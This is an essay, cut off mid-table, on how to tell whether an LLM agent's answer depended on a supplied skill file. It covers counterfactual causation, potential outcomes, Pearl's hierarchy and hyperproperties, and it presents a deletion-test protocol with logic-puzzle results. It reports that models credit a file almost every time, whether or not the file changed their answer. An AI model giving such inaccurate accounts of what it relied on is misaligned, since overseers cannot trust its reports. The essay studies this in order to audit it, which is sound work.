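# Why one run cannot show what an agent's decision depended on, and how deletion tests can

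## What it means for a decision to depend on something

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, a system that produces text, to work through a task step by step and reach a decision, such as an answer to a question or a change to some code. Developers give these agents documents, instructions and files of advice. People often want to know afterwards whether the agent decided as it did because of one of these items, or would have made the same decision without it. This is a question about cause and effect, and philosophers and statisticians had worked out exact ways to state it long before language models existed.

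An agent receives a logic puzzle about imaginary creatures. The puzzle says that Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a lorpusoid, every lorpusoid is a shumpusling, and every shumpusling is loud. It asks whether it is true or false that Alex is loud. The puzzle also contains irrelevant rules, and a solver who applies one of them backwards can reach the opposite conclusion. The agent also receives a file called "Forward Chaining", which says to start with the known facts and apply each rule only from its condition to its consequence. The agent writes out its reasoning, correctly answers "True", and cites Forward Chaining as the procedure it followed. Did its answer depend on the file?

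In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) generated 300 puzzles of this kind and ran twelve models on them with and without such files. The puzzles used nonsense vocabulary to make it harder for a model to answer from memory.

### How an agent arrives at an answer

The model's prompt is everything it receives as input, which here means the instructions, the puzzle and the file. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means that token is more likely to come next. The program turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

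A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a high temperature, the program picks lower-scoring tokens fairly often. At temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token (engineers call this greedy decoding), so the same prompt should give the same text. Hu and colleagues caution that the systems that run the models can introduce some variation even then.

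Many models write reasoning text before they answer. Each token of this text becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next, so an early step can affect the answer. An agent also has tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a command to open a file, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delivers files of procedural advice this way and calls them skills. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, an agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill in its prompt, and opens the full file when the task seems to call for it. A run is one execution of an agent, from input to decision. Its trace is the visible record of the reasoning, tool calls, citations and answer.

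### Had the file been absent

In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then added, as if restating the definition, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The definition describes regular succession, but the added words are a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, turned this counterfactual into a definition of causal dependence, in which one actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred had the second not occurred.

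Lewis judged counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds according to their overall resemblance to the actual one. "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C. Roughly, C must hold after the smallest change that makes A true. For the agent, the smallest change removes the file from the prompt and leaves the puzzle, the model, the settings and the other instructions as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, on the standard reading, the past stays fixed until about the moment of the change. This rules out what Lewis called backtracking, such as reasoning that the developer adds the file only for hard puzzles, so the puzzle would have been easier without it.

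Lewis distinguished dependence from causation. He counted an event as a cause whenever a chain of dependences links it to the effect, so an event can cause something that would have happened anyway.

Statisticians make the same comparison in different notation. In *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, Imbens and Rubin consider a person with a headache who may or may not take an aspirin. Y(Aspirin) is the state of the headache an hour later if the person takes one, Y(No Aspirin) is its state if the person does not, and the causal effect is the comparison of the two. Both are potential outcomes for the same person at the same time, and the definition is the same whichever one occurs. Similarly, let d(s) be the agent's decision with item s and d(none) its decision without the item, other things equal. The decision depends on the item when d(s) ≠ d(none). Hu and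 colleagues compute this inequality from pairs of runs and call the result reliance.

With two possible answers there are four cases. For the puzzle about Alex, where "True" is correct, they look like this:

| d(s), with the file | d(none), without it | Dependence | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | Yes | The file corrects the answer |
| True | True | No | None |
| False | True | Yes | The file spoils the answer |
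| False | False | No | None |

The agent answered "True" with the file, which puts it in one of the first two rows.

Saying that a decision depends on something also requires defining what counts as the same decision. Lewis remarked that if Socrates had fled and a lion had eaten him, "the death of Socrates" would have described a different event from his actual death. Similarly, removing the file will often change the wording of an agent's reasoning, so if the decision were the exact text, it would depend on many trivial features of the prompt. Hu and colleagues compare only the final answer from each output.

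If the agent samples at random, d(s) can differ between runs, so the definition has to use probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of Lewis's account, in which one event depends on another if the probability of the first would have been much lower without the second.

### What is easy to mistake for dependence

The presence of information in the prompt is weak evidence that a decision depended on it. If the agent would solve the puzzle unaided, Forward Chaining can appear word for word in the prompt without changing the answer. The presence of information inside the model is weak evidence too. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) draw an analogy with throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason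 to think that the pond represents the word.

A mention in the trace does not show dependence either, because the agent can credit Forward Chaining for a derivation it would have produced anyway.

Correlation across runs misleads when something else determines which runs get the file. Suppose an agent opens the file only for short puzzles. Short puzzles tend to be easier, so its answers will be right more often in runs with the file, even if the file has never changed an answer.

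A change in accuracy is a net figure, so gains and losses can cancel. Hu and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a file titled "Forward Chaining" that contained a different procedure. The model's accuracy over 300 puzzles fell by only about one percentage point. But 42 answers went from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong, so 88 decisions differed from those it made without the file.

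### Equations and interventions

The phrase "other things equal" hides a good deal, and a structural causal model is a way of making it explicit. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside, and further variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the others. Probabilities over the background variables complete it. For the agent, four equations will do:

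- file ← what the developer supplied
- reasoning ← f(puzzle, file, chance)
- answer ← g(puzzle, file, reasoning, chance)
- citation ← h(file, reasoning, answer, chance)

The puzzle, the developer's choice and the element of chance are background variables. In each equation, the right-hand side determines the left, never the reverse. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the rest alone. We find d(none) by replacing the first equation with "file ← none", keeping the same puzzle and chance values, and working down the list again. This may change the reasoning, and through it the answer. Replacing the equation for the citation instead leaves the answer unchanged, because the citation does not appear in the equation for the answer.

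So "other things equal" still lets the reasoning change with the file, because the reasoning is downstream of it. Holding the reasoning fixed would test only whether the file is a direct cause of the answer. On the interventionist account that Millière and Buckner apply to language models, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probabilities, while all other variables stay fixed. For the agent, this means that the file affects the answer by some route other than the written reasoning. Even if there is no such route, the answer may still depend on the file through the reasoning.

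Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show that observation and intervention can give opposite results. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take it, 74 percent survive, against 32 percent of those who do not. If the doctors' equation is overridden so that everybody takes the drug, 25 percent survive; if nobody takes it, 40 percent do. The drug does harm on average, but it looked beneficial because the doctors were giving it to people who already had good odds of survival, much as the agent above opened its file for the short puzzles.

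Language models suit this treatment unusually well because a programmer can record the randomness. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) treats each new token as a fixed function of the text so far and some random noise. Both this paper and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) add an independent random number to every token's score and take the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary random sampling. The programmer can store the numbers, change the prompt, and run the model again with the same noise.

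### Compared with what?

A claim that one thing depends on another is incomplete until it specifies an alternative. Holland (1986) argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, even if the other is simply the absence of the first. Often the alternative is obvious, as with taking aspirin or not taking it. Imbens and Rubin give a less clear example: "She got a good job last year because she went to college." If she had not gone, she might have joined the military or an artists' colony, and until someone specifies what she would have done, there is no definite job to compare hers with.

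Even when the alternatives are clear, whether one event caused another can also depend on which alternative we choose for comparison. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the cake. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer concludes that a causal claim relates four things, not two, and has the form "this *rather than that* caused this *rather than that*".

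Whether the answer to the puzzle about Alex depended on the file also varies with the comparison. Hu and colleagues ran the puzzle on a model called Qwen2.5-14B. It answered "False" with no file and "True" with a file called "Problem Formalization", a complete procedure that does not apply to puzzles of this kind. Suppose the running example uses this model, so that it also answers "True" with Forward Chaining. Then d(Forward Chaining) ≠ d(none), so the answer depended on having the file rather than no file. But d(Forward Chaining) = d(Problem Formalization), so the answer did not depend on having this file rather than the other one. Over all 300 puzzles, Forward Chaining raised this model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and the inapplicable file raised it by one, so the result on one puzzle does not show that any file would do as well as Forward Chaining.

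The general form is therefore d(s) ≠ d(s′), where s′ is a stated alternative and "none" is one possible choice. Even "none" can be ambiguous. For an agent with installed skills, it could mean removing a file's text but leaving its name in the prompt, or removing both, and an experimenter has to pick one. Vague alternatives create a bigger problem. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, argues that when the alternative is a whole class of things, a causal claim is well defined only if all members of the class stand in the right relation to the effect, or none does. On that view, "the answer depended on Forward Chaining rather than some other file" is definitely true or false only if every other file in the class would have changed the answer, or none would.

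## Why one run cannot settle dependence

Once we have stated the alternative, there is a definite answer to whether the agent's decision depended on Forward Chaining. The record of the run does not contain that answer. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Dependence is a relation between two decisions: d(s), which the agent makes with the item, and d(none), which it makes without it.
2. A run contains one of these decisions.
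3. For any recorded run, there are two possible systems that would both produce exactly that record but would make different decisions without the item.

Nobody can tell from the record alone whether the decision depended on the item, because the record would look the same either way.

The first premise is the definition that Lewis and the statisticians share. The second premise has an apparent exception. Suppose the agent answers "False", then opens the file and changes its answer to "True". The first answer may not be d(none), because d(none) is the decision the agent would have reached by the end of a run with no file. In such a run, it might have checked its work and corrected the mistake anyway.

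### Two agents, one record

The third premise needs a proof, and two short programs are enough.

```
follower(puzzle, file):
    if file is "Forward Chaining":
        write the forward derivation
        answer "True"
        cite "Forward Chaining"
    else:
        write the backward derivation
        answer "False"

citer(puzzle, file):
    write the forward derivation
    answer "True"
    if there is a file:
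        cite its name
```

Given the puzzle about Alex and the file, both agents derive the answer "True" and cite Forward Chaining, in traces that match character for character. Without the file, the follower answers "False" but the citer still answers "True", so only the follower's answer depended on the file.

The same construction works for any run. Given the run's record R, we can write two programs that both print R when the item is present. When the item is absent, one prints a record with a different decision and the other prints a record with the same decision. The construction fails only if the system has just one possible decision, in which case the decision cannot depend on anything.

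These programs are crude, but their existence is enough to prove the point. The record cannot imply dependence, because the citer could have produced it, or independence, because the follower could have. This does not make the two possibilities equally likely. Someone who has watched a model solve many similar puzzles may have good reason to favour one of them, and some outputs, such as a random password that appears nowhere else, could hardly have arisen without the item. But these judgements rely on knowledge of the system or the world that is not in the record.

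Real models can behave much like either program. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini solved nearly all 300 logic puzzles without the file, so Forward Chaining had almost nothing to correct. GPT-5.4-mini solved 29 percent without the file and 81 percent with it. The models credited the file almost every time, whether or not removing it changed the answer.

### The fundamental problem of causal inference

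Statisticians face the same obstacle with patients and pupils. Holland writes u for a unit, meaning the thing a treatment acts on, t for the treatment and c for the control. Yₜ(u) and Y꜀(u) are the unit's two potential outcomes, or responses, and the effect of t relative to c is the difference

Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

Each unit u receives either t or c, so nobody can observe both Yₜ(u) and Y꜀(u), or therefore the effect of t on u. Holland named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as a missing data problem, because at least one potential outcome is missing for every unit. For our agent, u is the puzzle about Alex on this occasion, t is supplying Forward Chaining and c is supplying no file. The record gives Yₜ(u) as "True" but does not contain Y꜀(u).

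In Holland's first example, a fourth-grade child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The child cannot also spend that year on the standard programme, so we will never see what difference the new one made.

In Holland's second example, u is a room, t means that he flicks the light switch, c means that he does not, and Y is whether the light is on shortly afterwards. Most people would say they can learn both values of Y by trying the switch. Holland replies that they are relying on assumptions about the room. If the light had been going on and off for no apparent reason, he could no longer learn by flicking the switch what would have happened otherwise. He stresses that the problem is about what we can *observe*. We can still learn about the missing value by assuming that units or occasions are alike, or by averaging over many units.

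An agent is more like the light than the child. Beckers (2025) points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that we cannot turn back time and give a model a different prompt on the same occasion. At temperature zero this hardly matters, because giving the model the other prompt later should produce the missing output. A model that samples at random is more like the flickering light. In both cases, the missing output must come from outside the original run.

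### Why more records may not help

If one record is too little, an obvious remedy is to collect thousands. A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues shows why this can fail.

The theorem builds on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three layers. The first layer concerns how often an outcome accompanies a condition when nobody interferes. The second concerns how often the outcome would occur if someone imposed the condition. The third concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the second and third layers with a bet in which you win $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. Choosing heads rather than tails makes no difference to your chances, but if you chose heads and lost, you would have won by choosing tails.

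For a given system, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if all structural causal models that fit every fact about the system at the lower layer also give the same answers at the higher layer. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no layer collapses to a lower one, so data at one layer almost always underdetermine the answers at higher layers. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because every model has a counterpart that generates the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

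The invented drug that looked helpful but did harm shows how this happens. Imagine 10,000 patients, of whom 2,500 have natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 percent of the resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. So 2,500 patients survive if everybody takes the drug, and 4,000 survive if nobody does, of whom 1,750 are resistant and 2,250 are not.

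The doctors, however, prescribe the drug mostly to resistant patients. Of the 2,900 patients who take it, 2,150 are resistant and survive. Of the 7,100 who do not take it, only 350 are resistant, and 2,270 survive.

| | Patients | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, took the drug | 2,900 | 2,150 | 0.74 |
| Observed, did not take it | 7,100 | 2,270 | 0.32 |
| If everybody took it | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
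| If nobody took it | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.40 |

Bareinboim and colleagues then write a second set of equations in which the drug does nothing and survival depends directly on the background factors that also determine who gets the drug. These equations produce the same number of patients as the first set for every combination of blood pressure, treatment and survival, but now 4,420 of the 10,000 survive whether or not anybody takes the drug. The hospital could not tell this useless drug from the harmful one, however many records it kept. Similarly, a reader cannot tell the follower from the citer using a single trace.

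Questions about particular patients belong to the third layer. Using the original equations, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that the drug would have saved only about 2 percent of the patients who went without it and died, and would have killed about 90 percent of those who went without it and survived. The doctors were therefore right to withhold it from most of these patients. No trial could check these figures directly, because nobody can go back and give these patients the drug. Two systems can produce the same results in every possible experiment and still differ in what would have happened to one patient, so even unlimited reruns can leave open what would have happened in a particular random run.

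The two short programs show that one run is not enough to settle dependence. The theorem shows that more evidence of the same kind need not help, because it concerns whole distributions, meaning the frequencies we would find with unlimited data. If a developer supplies the file every time, a million logs will contain no run without it. If the agent chooses when to open the file, the logs mix the effect of the file with the effect of whatever governs the choice. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) classifies causal questions by whether they concern marginal, joint or individual-level potential outcomes. Whether the answer about Alex depended on the file is an individual-level question, and overall frequencies can leave such questions open.

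Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, because assumptions about how a system works can justify causal conclusions from observations. They also describe an exception in which one variable copies another, so that experiments settle every counterfactual. A language model at temperature zero is also a favourable case. Beckers treats the prompt as a variable with no causes inside the model, so the output is the same whether an experimenter chose the prompt or a user happened to type it. An old log of the same puzzle with no file would therefore supply d(none) if the rest of the prompt and the settings matched, but that log would be the record of a second run.

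### The same result in computer security

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion while trying to define what it means for a system to keep a secret. Goguen and Meseguer's definition, called non-interference, applies to a system where some users have high security clearance and others have low clearance. The system meets the definition if removing the high-clearance users' commands would not change anything the low-clearance users see. In our terms, what the low-clearance users see must not depend on those commands.

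A trace is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one execution. Some security rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", can be checked one trace at a time. Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009) that non-interference is different, because whether it permits a trace depends on whether the system also has another trace that lacks the high-clearance commands.

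*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) proves that a family of related secrecy requirements are not properties of individual traces. If they were, any system that met such a requirement would still meet it after some of its traces were removed. A system that can produce every possible trace is secure, because anything a low-clearance user sees is compatible with anything the high-clearance users might have done. But suppose we keep only the traces in which each high-clearance input appears as low-clearance output one step later. The resulting system reveals the high-clearance inputs, so it fails the requirement.

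The same proof applies to the agent. If a system can answer either "True" or "False" with or without the file, then the possible answers do not depend on the file. If we keep only the cases "True with the file" and "False without it", we get a smaller system in which the file completely determines the answer. But both of the smaller system's records could also have come from the larger one.

Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of traces a hyperproperty. One example is the average response time over all executions, because nobody can tell from one slow response whether the average is acceptable. Another is the flow of information, which they tie to "correlations between (not within) executions". In standard logics for specifying how programs behave over time, formulas refer to only one execution path at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), by Clarkson, Finkbeiner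 and colleagues, therefore proposes two new logics whose formulas can refer to several paths at once.

Non-interference is a broader claim than the one about Alex, because it covers everything the system might do. For the single decision, we need only one particular pair of runs.

### What one pair of runs can prove

A 2-safety property is a hyperproperty that two finite traces are enough to refute. "The answer never depends on the file" is such a property for a deterministic agent. If the agent answers "True" with the Forward Chaining file and "False" without it, and nothing else differs, that pair of runs refutes the claim, whatever later runs show. It also proves that the answer to this puzzle depended on having this file rather than none.

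A matching pair proves much less. If a deterministic agent answers "True" both with and without the file, its answer to this puzzle did not depend on whether it had the file. The agent might still need the file for a longer puzzle, or answer differently if given a misleading file. To establish independence in general, we would have to check every relevant pair or prove something about the program itself.

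A match does not show that the item was inactive either. Hu and colleagues note that a file can alter a model's internal computation without altering its answer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example. An agent retrieves a value of 0 or 1. A later step usually copies this value, but reverses it one time in ten. The outcome is the average of the two values. Suppose the agent retrieved 1 and the later step reversed it to 0, which makes the outcome 0.5. If we change the retrieved value to 0 and keep the same random draw, the later step reverses it to 1, and the outcome is 0.5 again. The retrieved value affects the outcome directly and through the later step, and here the two effects cancel. If the later step had stayed at 0, the same change would have lowered the outcome to 0. In 20,000 simulated runs, the reversal occurred 9.7 percent of the time.

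Self-composition turns a question about two runs of a program into a question about one. It joins the program to a copy of itself with all the copy's variables renamed, runs the combined program once, and compares the two halves. Clarkson and Schneider generalise the method to properties that take any fixed number of traces to refute. Self-composition does not make one run of an agent enough to settle dependence, because the combined execution contains two of the agent's decisions.

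### Could a better record settle it?

The argument still applies if the log contains more than the visible text, which is only a small part of what happens in a run. In Clarkson and Schneider's framework, a state can contain any amount of detail, so a log that also recorded every activation (every number the model computed internally) would still be a single trace. This holds even though the follower and the citer would presumably leave different logs of this kind.

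We can also adapt the two-agent proof to neural networks. If a unit outputs zero throughout the run, changing its outgoing weights changes nothing in the log, because those weights are multiplied by zero. Without the file, the unit might become active, and those weights could then decide the answer. Two networks that differ only in those weights can therefore have identical activation logs but different values of d(none).

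An activation log is also easy to overinterpret. Researchers can often use a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a piece of information in a model's activations. But as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this does not show that the model uses the information to produce its output.

Detailed logs are still valuable because they preserve what someone would need to make a fair comparison later. Mahale argues that an agent's record should include the random draws from the original run, so that a reader can tell whether a zero effect came from an inactive step or from a cancellation. According to Mahale, the right to an explanation under the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2026, but the logging and documentation duties that could support an explanation do not apply until December 2027.

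A stronger objection is that someone with the weights, the surrounding program and the settings has the equations themselves, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent them from working out what the decision depended on. Bareinboim and colleagues say that anyone who knows the mechanisms can "read off" causal information by computing it or simulating the system. This is correct, and the argument covers only what follows from a record. But for a language model, the practical way to work out d(none) is to feed the prompt without the file through the weights, which is a second run. For programs as short as the follower and the citer, we can read the code instead, but we still have to trace what happens when there is no file.

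A tool call can show that a file's text entered the prompt and so could have affected the answer. It doesn't show that the text did affect it, because the citer could also open the file and give the same answer. If the file's text never entered the prompt and the agent had no other access to it, then the text made no difference in that run, although the file's name and description might have. One run can establish this only if we also know how the surrounding program delivers files.

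The order of events gives similarly one-sided evidence. If the agent wrote the citation after the answer, the citation did not cause the answer. But the agent also read the puzzle, the irrelevant rules and its other instructions before answering, and the order does not show which of them mattered. Even Hume's definition required a regular succession of similar events, which we cannot see in one run. Holland discusses a later theory by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in which an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one is only a "prima facie" cause. That cause is spurious if a still earlier event accounts for the connection, as when an agent opens its file only for short puzzles that it would have solved anyway. Holland also quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that observation without experiment "can ascertain sequences and co-existences, but cannot prove causation".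 For proof, Mill wanted someone to produce the supposed cause artificially and see whether the effect followed.

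## How a deletion test works

In a deletion test, an experimenter runs the agent again on the same puzzle without the file and treats the result as the answer the agent would have given in the original run had the file been absent. This substitution needs justification because the runs happen at different times, and the earlier one may have changed something that affects the later one. Holland described two ways to justify it, which he called the scientific and statistical solutions to the fundamental problem of causal inference.

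### Holland's two solutions

The scientific solution is to assume that a unit behaves in the same way on different occasions. Suppose the experimenter runs the agent first without the file and then with it. Holland says two assumptions make this a fair comparison. *Temporal stability* means that the answer without the file would be the same whenever the experimenter asked for it. *Causal transience* means that the first run does not affect the second. A light switch normally satisfies both assumptions. The fourth-grade child does not satisfy causal transience, because a year on the standard arithmetic programme would change what the child knows before starting the new one.

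A variant compares two units instead of two occasions. Laboratory scientists prepare two samples to be alike in every relevant respect, treat one, and assume that the other shows what the treated one would have done without treatment. Holland calls this assumption *unit homogeneity*. He stresses that nobody can test such assumptions directly, though careful work can make them plausible, if not certain.

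The statistical solution gives up on the individual unit and estimates an average over many. The average causal effect is

T = E(Yₜ − Y꜀) = E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀),

where E stands for the average over all units. The second form is useful because the two averages can come from different units. An experimenter could supply the file for a random half of the puzzles, withhold it for the other half, and compare the agent's accuracy. Random assignment makes it plausible that the puzzles with the file are no easier than the rest, unlike the case of the agent that opened its file only for short puzzles.

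An average effect is useful for decisions about a whole group, as in Holland's example of a state education director who wants to know which reading programme is best for all the first graders in the state. But if the effect varies a lot between children, the average may be irrelevant to a particular child, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". The average applies to each child only if the programme has the same effect on all of them, which Holland calls the assumption of constant effect. This assumption usually fails for right-or-wrong answers. A file can correct an answer, spoil it or leave its correctness unchanged, so if it raises accuracy by 17 percentage points, it must have affected some puzzles differently from others.

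We therefore need the scientific solution to find out whether the answer about Alex depended on the file. If the experimenter applies it to each of several hundred puzzles, they can also average the results.

### When software meets the conditions

A language model on a researcher's own computer comes close to meeting Holland's conditions. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same while it answers questions, so the first run does not change them. Greedy decoding removes the random draws. Researchers can also copy the weights exactly, which gives them two units more alike than any two laboratory samples.

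An agent with a memory is more like the child, because it may store something in the first run and retrieve it in the second. If the agent edits files, the second run may start with a different task. The experimenter then has to restore the memory and files before each run, or stop the agent before it acts. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with coding agents. When the agent proposes an action, the system removes or changes one remembered fact in a temporary copy of the agent's input, asks it to plan again, and compares the two proposals before the agent carries out either one. The stored memory does not change. Peng and colleagues also found that corrupting a single record in each of 150 coding tasks reduced the share that the agent completed correctly and safely from 80.7 to 38.7 percent.

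Temporal stability can be hard to achieve, even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

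In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them.

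Hardware can also change a model's responses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Hu and colleagues also tested, more than 90 percent of responses to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between the twelve set-ups when the model used a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2 percent did. In one 16-bit case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one set-up, but on another it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent.

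These differences may not appear every time. In a test of one prompt on the model Qwen3-8B, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the output from a batch of eight differed from the 58th token onwards from the output when the prompt was run alone. The outputs from batches of 32 and 128 were the same as when the prompt was run alone.

Experimenters have less control over models that a company hosts. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano reject any request that sets a temperature, so outsiders cannot run them greedily. Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. After that date, someone with a log of a GPT-5.1 agent's decision will be unable to make the second run through OpenAI's service to find out what the decision depended on.

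### The BACKTRACE protocol

Hu and colleagues call their version of the deletion test BACKTRACE. For each problem and each file, it works as follows:

1. **Fix the context.** The researchers keep the problem, the model, the rest of the prompt, the decoding settings and the length limits the same in both runs.
2. **Run the agent without the file.** They do this once for each problem and use the result as the baseline for every file they test.
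3. **Run the agent with the file.**
4. **Normalise both answers.** They convert each answer to a standard form, so that differences in wording do not count as different decisions.
5. **Compare the two answers.**

They also ask the agent which skills it used. They do this in a separate request after storing its answer, and they tell it not to solve the problem again, so the question cannot affect the decision.

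Normalising is simple for the logic puzzles, because the prompt asks for a derivation followed by "Answer: True" or "Answer: False" and the program reads only that last line. For mathematics, the program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5, for example, as the same answer. An agent that takes actions needs a more elaborate rule. Peng and colleagues break each proposed action into parts, such as the operation, its target and its arguments, and compare those. A rule that is too loose would hide real changes in the decision.

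Some outputs contain no readable answer, often because the model reached its length limit. Hu and colleagues count these outputs as wrong when calculating accuracy, but exclude the pair when calculating how often the file changed the answer. This matters most for the largest DeepSeek model, for which they could read only 78 to 87 percent of the logic answers, depending on the file.

### Reliance and utility

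Each pair of runs gives two numbers. Let d* be the correct answer, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Then

- reliance: r = [d(s) ≠ d(none)]
- signed utility: u = [d(s) = d*] − [d(none) = d*]

Reliance is 1 if removing the file changes the answer. Utility is +1 if the file turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference to correctness.

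The puzzle about Alex is one of Hu and colleagues' worked examples. Qwen2.5-14B answered "False" without a file and "True", which is correct, with Problem Formalization. So d(none) = False, d(s) = True and d* = True, which gives

- r = [True ≠ False] = 1
- u = [True = True] − [False = True] = 1 − 0 = +1.

The answer depended on the file, and the file helped, even though its procedure does not apply to this puzzle. Hu and colleagues claim only that the answer was sensitive to the file, not that the model carried out its procedure. The test cannot show whether the model took something useful from the file or whether the extra text only diverted it from a wrong line of reasoning. When asked afterwards, the model listed no skill as used.

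With only two possible answers, any change either corrects a wrong answer or makes a correct one wrong, so r = 1 exactly when u is +1 or −1. Mathematics problems have many possible answers, so a file can change one wrong answer into another. If the correct answer is 12 and the agent answers 10 without the file and 15 with it, then r = 1 but u = 0.

Averaging r over many problems gives the reliance rate, and averaging u gives the change in accuracy. For the logic puzzles, if every answer is readable, both follow from two counts:

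- reliance rate = (answers corrected + answers spoiled) / number of puzzles
- change in accuracy = (answers corrected − answers spoiled) / number of puzzles

### Puzzles, models and files

The 300 logic puzzles have proofs of two, four, six, eight or ten steps, with 60 puzzles of each length. Half of the statements are true. The irrelevant rules form three chains that end in the opposite conclusion, a trap for a solver who reverses a particular rule. A separate program checked the correct proof and the trap in every puzzle.

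The other 283 problems come from MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems. They have no built-in trap, so they show whether results from the artificial puzzles carry over to problems that people wrote for other reasons.

Hu and colleagues tested twelve small or mid-sized models. Six were openly available models that they ran themselves: Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, each in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other six were the "nano" and "mini" versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. All twelve did the logic puzzles, and six also did the mathematics.

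Each model faced every problem under seven conditions. These are the logic versions:

| Condition | Name on the file | Procedure in the file |
|---|---|---|
| None | No file | No file |
| Correct | Forward Chaining | Forward chaining |
| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | Forward chaining in different words |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | Forward chaining, plus permission to apply rules backwards |
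| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | Forward chaining |
| Content swap | Forward Chaining | Contradiction checking |
| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A complete procedure for another kind of problem |

Contradiction checking is also a sensible way to reason about logic. The agent starts from a proposed answer, tries to derive the opposite from the same facts and rules, and revises the answer if it succeeds. No file contains the answer to a problem.

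### How much the correct file changed

The results for the correct logic file varied enormously between models:

| Model | Accuracy without file | Accuracy with file | Change | Reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .48 | .43 | −.05 | .29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .57 | .74 | +.17 | .29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | .79 | .79 | .00 | .21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | .47 | .47 | −.01 | .38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | .68 | .68 | .00 | .33 |
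| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | .71 | .73 | +.03 | .20 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | .58 | .59 | .00 | .38 |
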